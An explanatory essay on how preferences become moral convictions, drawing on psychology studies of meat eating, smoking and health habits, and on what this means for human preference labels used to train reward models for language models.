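# How preferences become moralized and what that means for human feedback data

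## Preferences, moral judgments and how feedback data record them

Moralization is the process by which an object, habit or attitude gains moral significance for a person or a culture. Cigarette smoking is the usual example. Over some fifty or sixty years, many Americans came to see it as morally wrong rather than as a personal taste. Psychologists have studied moralization under this name since the 1990s, mostly in attitudes to food, tobacco and politics.

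Moralization matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on human choices. An annotator, a person who compares or rates model responses, reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Developers train the model to produce more of what annotators pick. An annotator may pick an answer because it is shorter or because the other answer struck them as morally wrong, and the record of the choice looks the same either way. Very little research directly connects moralization to training data, so much of what we can say about moral reactions in feedback is inferred from psychology.

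### Preference, convention and moral conviction

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews two decades of work on how people experience their own attitudes. Their framework, the domain theory of attitudes, has three categories.

A preference is a matter of taste. Someone who prefers blue to green does not think that people who prefer green are mistaken, and gets along well with them.

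A convention is a norm that a group shares, often because its members need to coordinate, and often backed by some authority. For example, Americans sincerely think it is wrong to drive on the left in the United States but find it acceptable in Britain.

A moral conviction is a person's belief that a particular attitude reflects their core sense of right and wrong. A vegetarian who refuses steak because they think killing animals is wrong has a moral conviction, and would think it wrong even in a country where everybody eats beef. Psychologists have also measured other differences between moral convictions and strong tastes, including that moral convictions are more resistant to authority and peer pressure.

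These categories describe a person's attitude to a topic, so the same topic can fall into different categories for different people. On abortion, some people would simply prefer to have protection against an unwanted pregnancy, others follow the doctrine of their religious community, and others hold a moral conviction on one side or the other. Skitka and colleagues criticise research that labels issues as moral or nonmoral without asking people how they see them. One study of the 2004 US presidential election concluded that the Iraq war and the economy had shaped voters' choices more than abortion and gay marriage had. It treated the first two as nonmoral issues and the other two as moral ones, without asking any voter whether the war was a moral matter to them. Someone auditing feedback data could easily make the same error by checking prompts about abortion for moral reactions but not prompts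 about recipes.

The alternative is to ask people directly. A typical questionnaire item has them rate, from 1 to 5, how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions". This method rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can tell when their attitude is moral. Skitka and colleagues support this with developmental work in which children as young as 39 months reliably distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. That is good evidence that people easily make the distinction in clear cases, but weaker evidence that an adult who has just chosen between two paragraphs can report how much of the choice was moral. Skitka and colleagues also acknowledge that people are not always good at explaining why an attitude is a moral one for them.

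The second assumption is that moral conviction comes in degrees. A person can find something faintly wrong, and the border between a faint conviction and a firmly held convention is not sharp. Sorting the choices in feedback data into "moral" and "not moral" will therefore always simplify, since a single choice can be a little of both.

### Moralization and demoralization

The psychologist Paul Rozin named this process moralization. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) defined it as morally neutral objects or activities acquiring moral qualities. They described it both in individuals, such as someone who reads a book on animal rights and starts to see eating meat as a moral issue, and in cultures, as when American attitudes changed toward slavery and, at the time of the paper, were changing toward cigarettes. They summarized moralization as turning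 preferences into values, which are more durable and more central to a person's sense of self. Rozin kept that summary in a 1999 follow-up, *The Process of Moralization*.

Skitka and colleagues use "moralization" a little more broadly. They treat moral conviction as a matter of degree, so any strengthening of it counts. A person who used to think eating meat was slightly wrong and now thinks it is very wrong has moralized the issue, even though they were never neutral about it.

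Moralization can also reverse. Rozin and colleagues called this "amoralization" and gave divorce and marijuana as examples, which Americans of the 1990s were coming to treat as personal choices. Skitka and colleagues call it "demoralization," the process in which an attitude loses moral significance. Psychologists know much less about it than about moralization.

People moralize at different times and to different degrees, so a group of annotators will include people at different stages on the same topic. Meat is probably one such topic. Skitka and colleagues estimate that roughly 2 to 6 percent of Americans identify as vegetarian, and cite a study in which 60 percent of self-identified vegetarians had eaten meat in the previous 48 hours. They infer that most Americans treat meat as a matter of taste or custom. A minority treat it as a serious moral matter, and no one can tell from a recipe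 request which kind of person will judge the answer.

Behaviour also doesn't reveal whether a preference is moral. People who avoid meat for health reasons would order much the same food in a restaurant as people who avoid it for moral or ecological reasons. Rozin and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 103 people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. They found that 24 percent agreed strongly with at least one health reason and with no moral or ecological reason, while 25 percent agreed strongly with at least one moral or ecological reason and with no health reason.

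### From a choice to a training signal

Annotators' choices are much the same kind of record as the waiter's. A user sends a model some text, called a prompt. The model produces two responses, and an annotator chooses between them. The recorded choice is a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this way of training models, reproduces a ChatGPT screen on which a user has asked for idioms about gambling. The screen shows two lists side by side under the question "Which response do you prefer?" The question leaves open what the preference should be based on.

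Other interfaces collect more or less detail. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, let visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's early research on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down. But much of this detail is lost before training. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the comparisons to two values, chosen and rejected. The label is then the same whether an annotator found the rejected response appalling or slightly wordy. Written critiques can record a reason, but developers seldom use them on a large scale.

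Developers give annotators instructions. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote pages of guidance on ranking responses by whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow such guidance or their own values.

Next comes the reward model, a model that developers train on preference labels so that it can score responses. The link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

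P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, an annotator is equally likely to pick either response. If A scores one point higher, the probability that an annotator picks A is about 0.73, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

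Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the training procedure computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that grows as the rejected response's score rises relative to the chosen one's, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. For a single pair with many annotators, if a share p of them picks A, the best-fitting difference r(A) − r(B) is log(p/(1 − p)). If three quarters pick A, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1, and if they split evenly, it is zero. Real datasets usually have many pairs but few annotators per pair. The reward model is a neural network that takes the text as input, so training on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses.

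In the last stage, which no longer involves the annotators, the assistant writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, drop the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels, using the same formula.) Lambert objects that a single number has to represent tone, length, format, taste and helpfulness, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture, and that developers then optimize hard for that number. He also recalls the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same as a preference. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for this difference. It converts choices into scores, which people then read as a measure of what annotators value.

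Human labels are no longer the default source of comparisons. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts the cost of AI feedback at under a cent per prompt, against one to ten dollars or more for a human label, but reports that leading developers still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. Anthropic still engages workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also has Claude rank possible responses based on a written constitution, which describes the values the company wants the model to have.

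### One steak dinner, four annotators

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a quick steak dinner recipe. Response A gives one. Response B gives the same recipe and adds two sentences suggesting that the user think about what the animal went through. Four annotators compare the two responses.

| Annotator's reason | Kind of judgment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A is shorter | Stylistic preference | A |
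| Lecturing people is disrespectful | Moralized judgment | A |
| Eating meat is wrong | Moralized judgment | B |
| B feels friendlier | Stylistic preference | B |

A stylistic preference is a preference about the form of a response, such as its length, layout or tone, that the person regards as a matter of taste. A moralized judgment is based on a moral conviction about something in the response. The dataset records only the resulting label, not which kind of judgment produced it.

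The row with "disrespectful" needs a caveat, because the word can be a complaint about manners. The domain theory would class that complaint as convention, since it means only that assistants aren't supposed to talk that way. The annotator in the example also thinks it wrong for anyone to treat an adult's dinner as an occasion for correction, whatever the local etiquette. Another annotator could use the same word and mean only the manners, so even a written reason would not always show which kind of judgment the annotator made.

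Response B is a moralizing response, a model output that itself passes moral comment, as anyone can check by reading the two added sentences. A moralized judgment is a fact about the annotator. The two can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse. An annotator who chooses B because it seems friendlier has chosen a moralizing response without any moral reaction, while one who objects to lecturing has had a moral reaction and chosen the response that contains no moral comment. Moralized judgments can also arise when neither response moralizes. An annotator comparing two plain recipes, one for beef and one for veal, may choose between them because of a conviction about the treatment of calves, which a search of the responses for moral vocabulary would not detect.

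The example also shows that moral reactions can favour either response. Conviction about animals favours B, and conviction about respect favours A. With two votes each way, the best-fitting difference in score is zero, the same as if four indifferent people had tossed coins and split evenly. If a second person who objects to lecturing replaces the annotator who thinks meat is wrong, three of the four labels are A and the difference rises to 1.1. Three people with a mild taste for short answers and one with a taste for friendly ones would have produced the same figure. Whether any of these moral reactions is a defect in the data depends on what the annotators were asked to judge.

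Annotators' reasons matter because they lead to different choices on other pairs. Suppose the next pair sets a long, chatty recipe with no moral comment against a brief one that ends with a single line on animal welfare. The annotator who chose A for its brevity would now choose the brief recipe, while the one who chose A out of dislike for lecturing would choose the chatty one. A label for A is equally consistent with a rule that rewards short answers, a rule against unrequested moral comment, and a cruder rule against any mention of animal welfare, so a reward model could learn any of them. An assistant trained on the crude rule might become evasive when a user asks outright whether it is wrong to eat steak, although none of the four annotators wanted that. More labels help distinguish these rules only if they include pairs in which length, moral comment and subject matter vary separately.

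## How smoking, meat eating and health habits became moral matters

An annotator who thinks eating meat is wrong probably did not always think so. Psychologists have studied how people come to hold such views mainly by looking at smoking, meat eating and health habits such as exercise or vaccination. They largely agree on how this change unfolds but disagree about what causes it. Some think the main cause is emotion, especially disgust, while others think people moralize a habit when they believe it hurts somebody.

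Knowing whether disgust or perceived harm is the main cause of moralization would help someone who audits feedback data guess which prompts provoke moral reactions. If disgust is the main cause, those prompts would be about topics like slaughter, sex and bodily waste, but they would include much ordinary advice if the main cause is perceived harm, since bad advice about driving, medicine or raising children can hurt someone.

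### Smoking and moral piggybacking

Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) argue in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* that Americans came to condemn smoking morally only after it became clear that secondhand smoke harms children.

For *The Moralization of Cigarette Smoking in the United States* (1999), Paul Rozin and Leher Singh asked Americans, among other things, whether smoking disgusted them, how harmful they thought it was and whether they considered it immoral. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) reports that disgust predicted the view that smoking is immoral more strongly than the belief that it is harmful did. There was also some evidence that people who thought secondhand smoke was harmful were more likely to consider smoking immoral.

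A survey taken once can't show whether people condemn smoking because it disgusts them or come to find it disgusting after deciding it is wrong. The result for secondhand smoke is a reminder that harming oneself differs from harming others. A smoker who damages only their own lungs may seem merely foolish, but smoking in a child's bedroom also harms the child.

In *The Process of Moralization*, published the same year, Rozin proposed that moralization often starts from concerns about health, including addiction, and that predominantly Protestant cultures seem to promote it. He also described a mechanism he called moral piggybacking, in which a person has an experience or learns a fact that connects an activity to a moral principle they already hold. For example, someone who has always believed that killing is wrong may realize that eating meat depends on killing, and begin to apply that principle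 to their diet.

Piggybacking can turn almost any choice into a moral one. Feinberg and colleagues give an example that resembles an annotator's task. A shopper choosing between a Mac and a PC normally compares speed, looks and price. If the shopper cares about fairness and learns that one manufacturer treats its workers unfairly, the choice can become a moral matter.

A preprint, *Moralization by Analogy*, reports two experiments on a closely related mechanism, with 292 and 234 participants. Participants judged a neutral action after reading about an immoral one that was either analogous or unrelated to it. The analogy made the neutral action seem more immoral only if participants found the two actions comparable and strongly condemned the immoral one. Participants who thought the analogy was poor moralized the neutral action less than those who read about an unrelated action. Part of this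 pattern may arise because people already inclined to condemn the neutral action have a reason to find the comparison apt. The experiments also measured how wrong an action seemed, which is not quite the same as a lasting conviction about it.

### The push-pull model

Feinberg and colleagues combined emotion, piggybacking and resistance in their push-pull model of moralization. In this model, moralization begins with something morally evocative, such as a video, a news report or a conversation. Suppose a habitual meat eater watches a film shot inside a factory farm. The film may arouse moral emotions like guilt, disgust or outrage, and it may prompt moral thoughts, such as that the animals suffer or that paying for this conflicts with the viewer's beliefs about cruelty. These emotions and thoughts push the viewer towards seeing meat as a moral issue. Feinberg and colleagues leave open whether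 each works alone, whether one produces the other, or whether moralization needs both.

The viewer also has motives to keep eating meat. Meat tastes good, and someone who gives it up may become the awkward guest at family dinners. To keep the habit without feeling guilty, the viewer may decide that animals barely feel pain, that others are responsible, or that eating meat is natural. The viewer may also resent the pressure and become more favorable to eating meat, a response psychologists call reactance.

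The pushes and pulls eventually balance out, leaving the viewer moralizing meat to some degree, or perhaps not at all. The next film or argument starts the process again from that point, so a person can come to see meat as more of a moral issue over time, or less of one, without any single moment of conversion.

A model with forces in both directions can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It is informative only if the specific pushes and pulls in it predict who changes, and the three studies in the same paper tested whether they do.

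### Following meat eaters over time

The first study followed students in a compulsory introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto Scarborough. Their professor regularly brought up animal welfare, lecturing on cruel past experiments, such as Harlow's work with monkeys, and on evidence that animals people eat have sophisticated minds. Halfway through the course, the students wrote a short opinion piece on whether humans should eat meat. Of roughly 650 students, 611 filled in at least one of three questionnaires, given at the start, around the middle and after the end.

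Four items measured moralization, among them how far a student's position on meat reflected core moral beliefs and how far they "just know" that eating it is wrong. Other items asked about possible causes:

- "meat emotions", meaning the guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness that students felt when they thought about eating meat;
- "animal emotions", meaning sympathy and compassion for the animals;
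- how much suffering they believed meat eating causes;
- piggybacking, or how far the professor's remarks made them think about their own morality and about moral values in general;
- how tasty they found meat.

Each of these predicted moralization on its own. Students whose guilt or disgust rose during the course also tended to moralize more, and students who found meat tastier moralized less. When Feinberg and colleagues put all the predictors into one statistical model, only meat emotions and piggybacking still predicted moralization, and the amount of suffering a student perceived no longer did.

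The second and third studies replaced the course with a month-long series of online sessions, in which participants alternated between answering questionnaires and watching videos about the suffering of farm animals. The second study recruited American meat eaters through a survey company. The third recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept only frequent meat eaters who had answered "not at all" when asked whether eating meat is immoral. The third study therefore came closest to observing moralization from its start.

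In each study the researchers also sorted participants into groups by how their moralization scores moved.

| Study | People who completed every wave | Clear rise | Little or no change | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students | 135 | 48 | 47, plus 40 who already scored high | no such group |
| 2: survey panel | 239 | 57 | 46 | 136 |
| 3: Mechanical Turk | 350 | 46 | 106, who rose slightly | 136 |

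(The three groups in the third study add up to 288 rather than 350, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.)

In both video studies, more people's moralization scores fell than clearly rose. Feinberg and colleagues interpret the declines as reactance to videos whose purpose was obvious. But the declines averaged only about 0.05 points per wave on a five-point scale, and some of that may be noise. In the second study, the people who moralized gained about 0.4 points per wave. The rises were steady, with no sign of a sudden jump.

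Meat emotions and piggybacking remained the strongest predictors. In the second study, animal emotions still had a weaker effect. In the third, which measured every predictor at every wave, a one-point difference in piggybacking was associated with a 0.44-point difference in moralization, and a one-point difference in meat emotions with a 0.16-point difference. Perceived suffering, sympathy, tastiness, the similarity of animals to humans and the naturalness of meat no longer had a detectable effect of their own. Further analysis suggested that they affected moralization through meat emotions and piggybacking. For example, a viewer who became more convinced that animals suffer also felt more guilt and made more connections to existing principles, and those changes predicted moralization.

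The evidence for piggybacking is weaker than the figure of 0.44 suggests. Asking whether a lecture on meat makes someone think about their own morality is close to asking whether they see meat as a moral issue. Feinberg and colleagues reply that the two sets of answers correlated only moderately when first measured, at about 0.4, so participants didn't treat the questions as the same. Some overlap is still likely. None of the three studies had a comparison group that watched unrelated videos, so they are better evidence about who moralized than about how much the videos moralized people. Many participants also dropped out.

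The effects remained after controlling for changes in participants' general attitude to eating meat, which is evidence against the explanation that the videos simply persuaded people to like meat less. In the third study, people who moralized were also more willing than others to protest or lobby against killing animals for meat, which someone who merely liked meat less would have little reason to do.

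Demographic traits were a poor guide to who would moralize. Gender, age and ethnicity did not predict it in the first study. In the third, women, white participants and more religious participants were more likely to moralize, but political ideology made no difference in either video study. *Moralization* (Zhang, 2026), a review of the field, cites other work in which conservatives moralized neutral behaviours more. The importance of morality to a person's self-image was a better predictor. Each additional point on a five-point measure of this importance nearly tripled the odds that a participant in the third study would moralize. A company that wanted to know which of its annotators are prone to moral reactions would probably learn more from a few such questions than from age or party, though this is an inference from studies in which people watched videos about farms.

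Annotators who spend weeks on prompts about farming might also gradually moralize the subject, or become irritated and moralize it less. Their early and late labels would then differ even if the guidelines and the quality of the responses stayed the same.

### Disgust or perceived harm

Wisneski and Skitka (2017) tried to separate disgust from harm in an experiment that *Attitude Moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) describes. Participants pressed a key to report whether a picture or a word had appeared on a screen, in what they thought was a quick recognition task. One group saw pictures of aborted fetuses, another saw abused animals, a third saw disgusting scenes without a victim, such as overflowing toilets, and a control group saw everyday objects. Each picture appeared for either 250 milliseconds, long enough to see it consciously, or 14 milliseconds, which is too short.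 They then took part in a supposedly unrelated study that measured their moral conviction about abortion.

Only people who had consciously seen the pictures of fetuses showed more conviction than the control group. The pictures of toilets and abused animals were also disgusting but did not have this effect. Neither did the pictures shown for 14 milliseconds, although a pilot test had shown that they could arouse disgust. A second experiment repeated the result and found that disgust, rather than anger or perceived harm, statistically accounted for the effect of the fetus pictures.

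These results count against a popular theory of moral judgment, the social intuitionist model of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. On that model a gut feeling can shape a moral judgment even when the person doesn't know where the feeling came from, so a strong enough disgust from any source should moralize abortion. In the experiments the disgust had to concern abortion itself. (The wider evidence on stray disgust is poor as well. A meta-analysis found that unrelated disgust, such as a bad smell in the room, has at most a very small effect on how harshly people judge.)

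Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed Americans in September 2012 and again shortly before that year's presidential election. Participants reported how hostile, fearful or enthusiastic Barack Obama and Mitt Romney made them feel. They also wrote what they expected to happen if each man won, and rated how harmful or beneficial that would be. Enthusiasm for the preferred candidate predicted a later rise in moral conviction about him, and hostility towards the other candidate predicted a rise in conviction about that one. Fear, expected harms and expected benefits did not predict a change in conviction.

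Skitka and colleagues concluded from these three studies that moralization comes from emotion about the issue itself and probably does not depend on perceptions of harm. They added that three studies cannot establish how moralization works for everyone in all circumstances.

Pratt and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people judge an act by how closely it matches a template of a wrongdoer who intentionally hurts a vulnerable victim. Child abuse fits this template much better than double-parking does. Health habits rarely involve any intention to hurt, but the theory predicts that people will moralize them more if they seem to harm someone. The researchers ran five studies with 2,055 Americans in all, counting a pilot.

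The first study produced a questionnaire that separately measures how much people think poor health harms oneself, particular other people and society. In the second, with 700 participants, only perceived harm to other people predicted how much someone moralized health. With the other measures held constant, a person one standard deviation higher on that measure scored half a standard deviation higher on moralization. A general tendency to feel disgust did not predict moralization. The third study looked at eight specific issues, and perceived harm to others predicted moralization for seven of them, including exercise, smoking, weight gain and flu shots. The exception was access to health insurance, which people moralized more if they saw poor health as harmful to oneself.

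Those studies were correlational, so Pratt and colleagues followed them with experiments. In the fourth study, 196 people read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded community festival while ill. A doctor has told Jordan either that the illness is extremely contagious or that it poses no risk to others. Jordan either looks normal or is covered with boils and rashes, some oozing. Each participant read one of the four combinations and rated how much of a moral issue Jordan's behaviour was for them.

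Whether the illness was contagious accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings (η² = .34). The boils accounted for almost none of it (η² = .002), and adding them to a contagious illness did not significantly change its effect. A pilot study had confirmed that readers found the version with boils more disgusting, so the manipulation had worked.

The fifth study used sleeping aids, which few people regard as a moral matter. Its 282 participants first read that Jordan had started or stopped taking them. They then read that decisions like Jordan's cause, or prevent, 2,000 traffic deaths a year. Average moralization rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. The rise was about as large for preventing deaths as for causing them, which suggests that people can moralize behavior they approve of as well as behavior they condemn. But the study had no control group that read a second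 text without traffic deaths, so part of this small rise may come from asking people about morality twice.

The two research groups disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they manipulated different kinds of disgust. In the festival story, contagion is a reason why Jordan should have stayed at home, but boils are not once a doctor has ruled out infection. The toilets in Wisneski and Skitka's study were just as irrelevant to abortion, and they had no effect either. The experiments therefore agree that disgust does little when it is irrelevant to the moral question. The festival study did not test relevant disgust, so it can't show whether the two groups agree about that kind. The comparison is also imperfect because readers in the pilot rated the behaviour itself as more disgusting when Jordan had boils, so some of the disgust did attach to the act.

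The two groups also measured harm differently. The election study asked people to reflect on the consequences of a presidency and rate them. Skitka and colleagues acknowledge that such considered judgments may differ from a quick sense that somebody is being hurt. A picture of an aborted fetus may give that quick sense to a viewer who sees the fetus as a victim, in which case it conveys harm as well as disgust. Views about harm also had less room to change on abortion. Most American adults have heard the arguments about whether abortion harms anyone, and a quarter-second glimpse of a photograph is unlikely to change their minds. By contrast, participants knew nothing about Jordan's illness until they read the story.

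Pratt and colleagues tested only disgust, so we can infer little about anger or guilt from their results. Feinberg's "meat emotions" included both, and hostility in the election study combined anger with disgust. Perhaps people first notice that someone is being hurt, then feel angry or guilty, and moralize the issue as a result. Manipulating harm would then have a large effect, as in the festival story, but measured harm would no longer predict moralization in any statistical model that included the emotions, as happened with perceived suffering in the meat studies. This account fits the election study less well, because enthusiasm for a candidate increased conviction there and beliefs about the benefits of his presidency did not.

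Newer work also weakens the strong form of the original doubt about harm. Zhang cites experiments in which thinking about the harm done by water shortages or racial discrimination predicted more moralized attitudes. Wisneski, one of the original doubters, led the research on water.

On current evidence, telling people that a behaviour endangers others reliably makes them see it as a moral issue, but unrelated disgust does not reliably do so. Emotion about the issue itself probably matters, but researchers have not yet established whether it can moralize something that seems harmless. An auditor would therefore do better to look for responses that suggest harm to others than for responses that are merely unpleasant. For example, an annotator may be disgusted by a graphic answer about treating an infected wound without judging it morally, but may make a moral judgment about a bland answer on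 driving home after two glasses of wine.

### Recognition, amplification and demoralization

Some of the confusion arises because "moralization" covers more than one change. Rhee, Schein and Bastian (2019) sorted the existing research by what people moralize (a particular action, a general attitude or an entity such as an animal) and by the kind of change involved. Moral recognition is the shift from seeing something as neutral to seeing it as a moral matter, and moral amplification is the strengthening of an existing moral view.

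The domain model of moralization applies the same distinction to preferences, conventions and moral convictions, and adds the reverse process, demoralization. Someone may go through recognition, amplification and demoralization with a single habit, or stop after recognition. The annotator in the steak example who thinks eating meat is wrong could be anywhere from recognition to a conviction strong enough to outweigh everything else in the two responses.

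The studies described above concern different stages of this scheme. The third meat study was mostly about recognition, because its participants initially denied that eating meat was at all immoral. Many participants in the abortion experiments probably had some moral view already, so for them the experiments were about amplification. Skitka and colleagues suggest that the causes may differ by stage, with quick intuitions first drawing attention to a moral aspect and emotion about the issue then leading people to moralize it further.

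If harm mainly caused recognition and emotion mainly caused amplification, the dispute over causes would largely disappear. The festival and sleeping-aid experiments give that idea little support. Information about harm had a large effect in the festival experiment, even though many people already condemn going out while contagious, as Pratt and colleagues concede. It had a small effect in the sleeping-aid experiment, where participants started near neutral. The comparison is rough, since contagion at a festival is also a far more direct danger than the one described by a statistic about drowsy drivers. A fairer test would vary harm and disgust in the same way for a neutral topic and a contested one, and follow people for longer than one session.

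Research on reappraisal, in which people deliberately reinterpret a situation to change how they feel about it, suggests one way demoralization might work. Feinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who reappraised their moral emotions became less judgmental of behaviour they disapproved of. Zhang suggests training people in intellectual humility and reminding them that moral values differ between groups, because people who think in these ways tolerate opposing views better. But tolerance isn't the same as demoralization, since a vegetarian can learn to be patient with meat eaters and still think that eating meat is wrong.

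In the 2026 review, Zhang argues that the earlier models describe what happens inside a person but neglect social conditions, and proposes a "cognitive-affective-social" model that includes both. In this model, inequality, strict social norms and crises make people feel threatened, and threatened people moralize more. The supporting evidence includes a study of 41 countries, in which people in more unequal societies condemned wrongdoing more harshly, and several studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, when masks and social distancing became moral issues within months. Most of this evidence is correlational, and the review does not test the hypothesis that threat is the link.

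Some of the review's claims should be checked against its sources. It treats Rozin and Singh's survey as showing that information about health hazards increases blame for smoking, but it would take an experiment to show that. It also equates the "pull" in the push-pull model with demoralization. In Feinberg and colleagues' version, the pull mostly keeps people from moralizing an issue, as when someone who loves meat watches the videos and remains unmoved.

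The review finds that people moralize the use of artificial intelligence itself. In one 2025 study, more than 60 percent of respondents who resisted AI gave moral reasons, so some annotators may have moral views about the system whose answers they are comparing. The review also finds that cultures differ in what they moralize. Zhang reports that people in collectivist cultures tend to see uncivil acts like spitting and littering as immoral, while Westerners tend to reserve the word for clearly harmful acts such as cheating on a partner. If these differences carry over to annotation, annotators in one country could treat rudeness in an accurate answer as a moral matter, while those in another treat it as a matter of style.

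## What changes in a judgment once it is moral

Moral and health vegetarians may eat much the same food, but Rozin and colleagues predicted that moral vegetarians would collect more reasons for avoiding meat, refuse more kinds of animal food, find meat more disgusting, and like its taste and smell less. If moral objections to a response differ from complaints about its style in similar ways, an auditor might be able to tell them apart.

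### Moral and health vegetarians

Respondents filled in the questionnaires in 1987, after seeing advertisements on the University of Pennsylvania campus or a sign in a nearby natural-food store. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each of 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat, and marked which had been among their first reasons. Rozin and colleagues then compared 36 people who started with moral or ecological reasons but no health reasons with 26 who started with health reasons but no moral or ecological ones.

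| Average score | Moral origin | Health origin | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all 20 reasons | 67.7 | 57.7 | 100 |
| Agreement with the 9 reasons outside morality, ecology and health | 28.5 | 24.9 | 45 |
| Range of animal foods rejected | 23.8 | 19.9 | 27 |
| Disgust at meat | 9.9 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Liking for the taste, smell, texture and look of meat | 13.4 | 15.5 | 36 |

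The figures of 67.7 and 57.7 are sums of agreement ratings, not counts of reasons. They also favour the moral group, because seven of the 20 reasons were moral or ecological and only four were about health. Without those 11 reasons, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.6.

Even the smaller gap may partly reflect moral reasons. In *Revisiting the morality of vegetarianism and veganism*, Leong, Chan and colleagues planned a replication with 830 Americans. Nuijten (2025) approved the plan before any data existed and published the reviewers' comments in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*. One reviewer, Ben De Groeve, objected that some of the supposedly nonmoral reasons could be moral, such as the claim that killing and eating animals makes people more violent. Three of the nine remaining reasons concern such effects on character. The moral group averaged 3.0 on these three and the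 health group 2.2, so these reasons account for about 2.4 points of the 3.6-point gap. There is little sign that moral vegetarians also cared more about reasons such as the price of meat.

The result for foods rejected has a different problem, but it probably stands. According to the reviews that Nuijten published, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the replication team recalculated it from the printed averages and standard deviations. But one of those standard deviations, 9.6, can't be right. Scores run from 9 (readily eats all nine foods on the list) to 27 (refuses them all), so a group that averages 23.8 can't have a standard deviation much above 7. If 9.6 is a misprint for 3.6, the test statistic is about 4.4, close to the 4.51 that Rozin and colleagues reported.

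The researchers measured disgust partly by asking respondents to imagine that a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen into a soup they liked. The more strongly people endorsed moral and ecological reasons for avoiding meat, the less they liked the soup afterwards (r = −.51, holding health reasons constant). Since they could not have tasted the broth, they were reacting to the idea of it.

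The prediction about liking failed, because the moral group liked the sensory qualities of meat only slightly less and the difference was not significant. Across the whole sample, moral reasons were almost unrelated to liking the taste once health reasons were held constant (r = −.02). Smell was a partial exception, since people with stronger moral reasons did like it less (r = −.33). In an earlier study by Amato and Partridge, 48 percent of vegetarians reported cravings for meat, and moral vegetarians had them as often as health vegetarians.

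People can reject something on moral grounds and still enjoy it. An annotator may find a response clear, friendly and well organised, but still vote against it because they think it condones something wrong. We would miss such votes if we looked for moral rejection only among responses with low style ratings.

The study is weak evidence that the two groups like meat equally. With so few people, the health group could plausibly like meat anywhere from 6 points more than the moral group to 2 points less. Leong and colleagues therefore planned to test for a difference too small for the original study to detect. Rozin and colleagues describe their sample as neither random nor large, and people who answer an advertisement about avoiding meat may have unusually strong views on it.

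As with smoking, a single survey can't show whether the disgust or the moral objection came first. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* reviews whether disgust comes before or after giving up meat, and treats it as unsettled because most studies recruited vegetarians who already felt disgust.

Disgust at meat isn't necessarily moral either. Neuroscience News reports an online study of 252 people who reject meat, mostly vegetarians, and 57 omnivores. Vegetarians responded to pictures of meat much as meat eaters responded to the idea of eating faeces, but they responded quite differently to vegetables they disliked. The lead researcher, Elisa Becker, suggests in the University of Exeter's *Vegetarians’ disgust at eating meat match feelings on eating human flesh* that this reaction evolved to protect people from pathogens in meat.

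### Properties of moral convictions

Skitka and colleagues review evidence on a much wider range of attitudes, though most of them are political.

People tend to regard their moral convictions as facts that hold everywhere. Morgan and Skitka (2020) asked participants how strong their moral conviction was on issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and how far they considered their position objectively true and universally applicable. Across 21 issues in three studies, moral conviction correlated at .50 with perceived objectivity and at .44 with perceived universality. These correlations are substantial for survey research, but conviction still accounts for only a quarter of the variation in perceived objectivity, so plenty of people must hold a firm moral view without thinking of it as a fact.

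Moral convictions also make people less willing to defer to authority. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of states to decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide. Before the ruling, researchers had measured how legitimate participants considered the Court. The strength of participants' moral conviction about assisted suicide predicted their reactions to the ruling better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. Opponents with strong convictions thought the decision was unfair and not binding, even if they had previously trusted the Court.

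A fair procedure doesn't necessarily make a decision seem fair to people with strong moral convictions about the issue. In an experiment by Bauman and Skitka (2009), a group decided how to divide a donation to a charity whose aims agreed or conflicted with the participant's position on abortion. Only some participants had a say in the decision. Participants with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the fairness of the decision only by whether the charity shared their position.

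Resentment of a decision can make people more likely to break unrelated rules. Mullen and Nadler (2008) told participants about legal decisions, then gave them a questionnaire and a pen to return at the end. Participants were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had opposed their moral convictions than if it had supported them.

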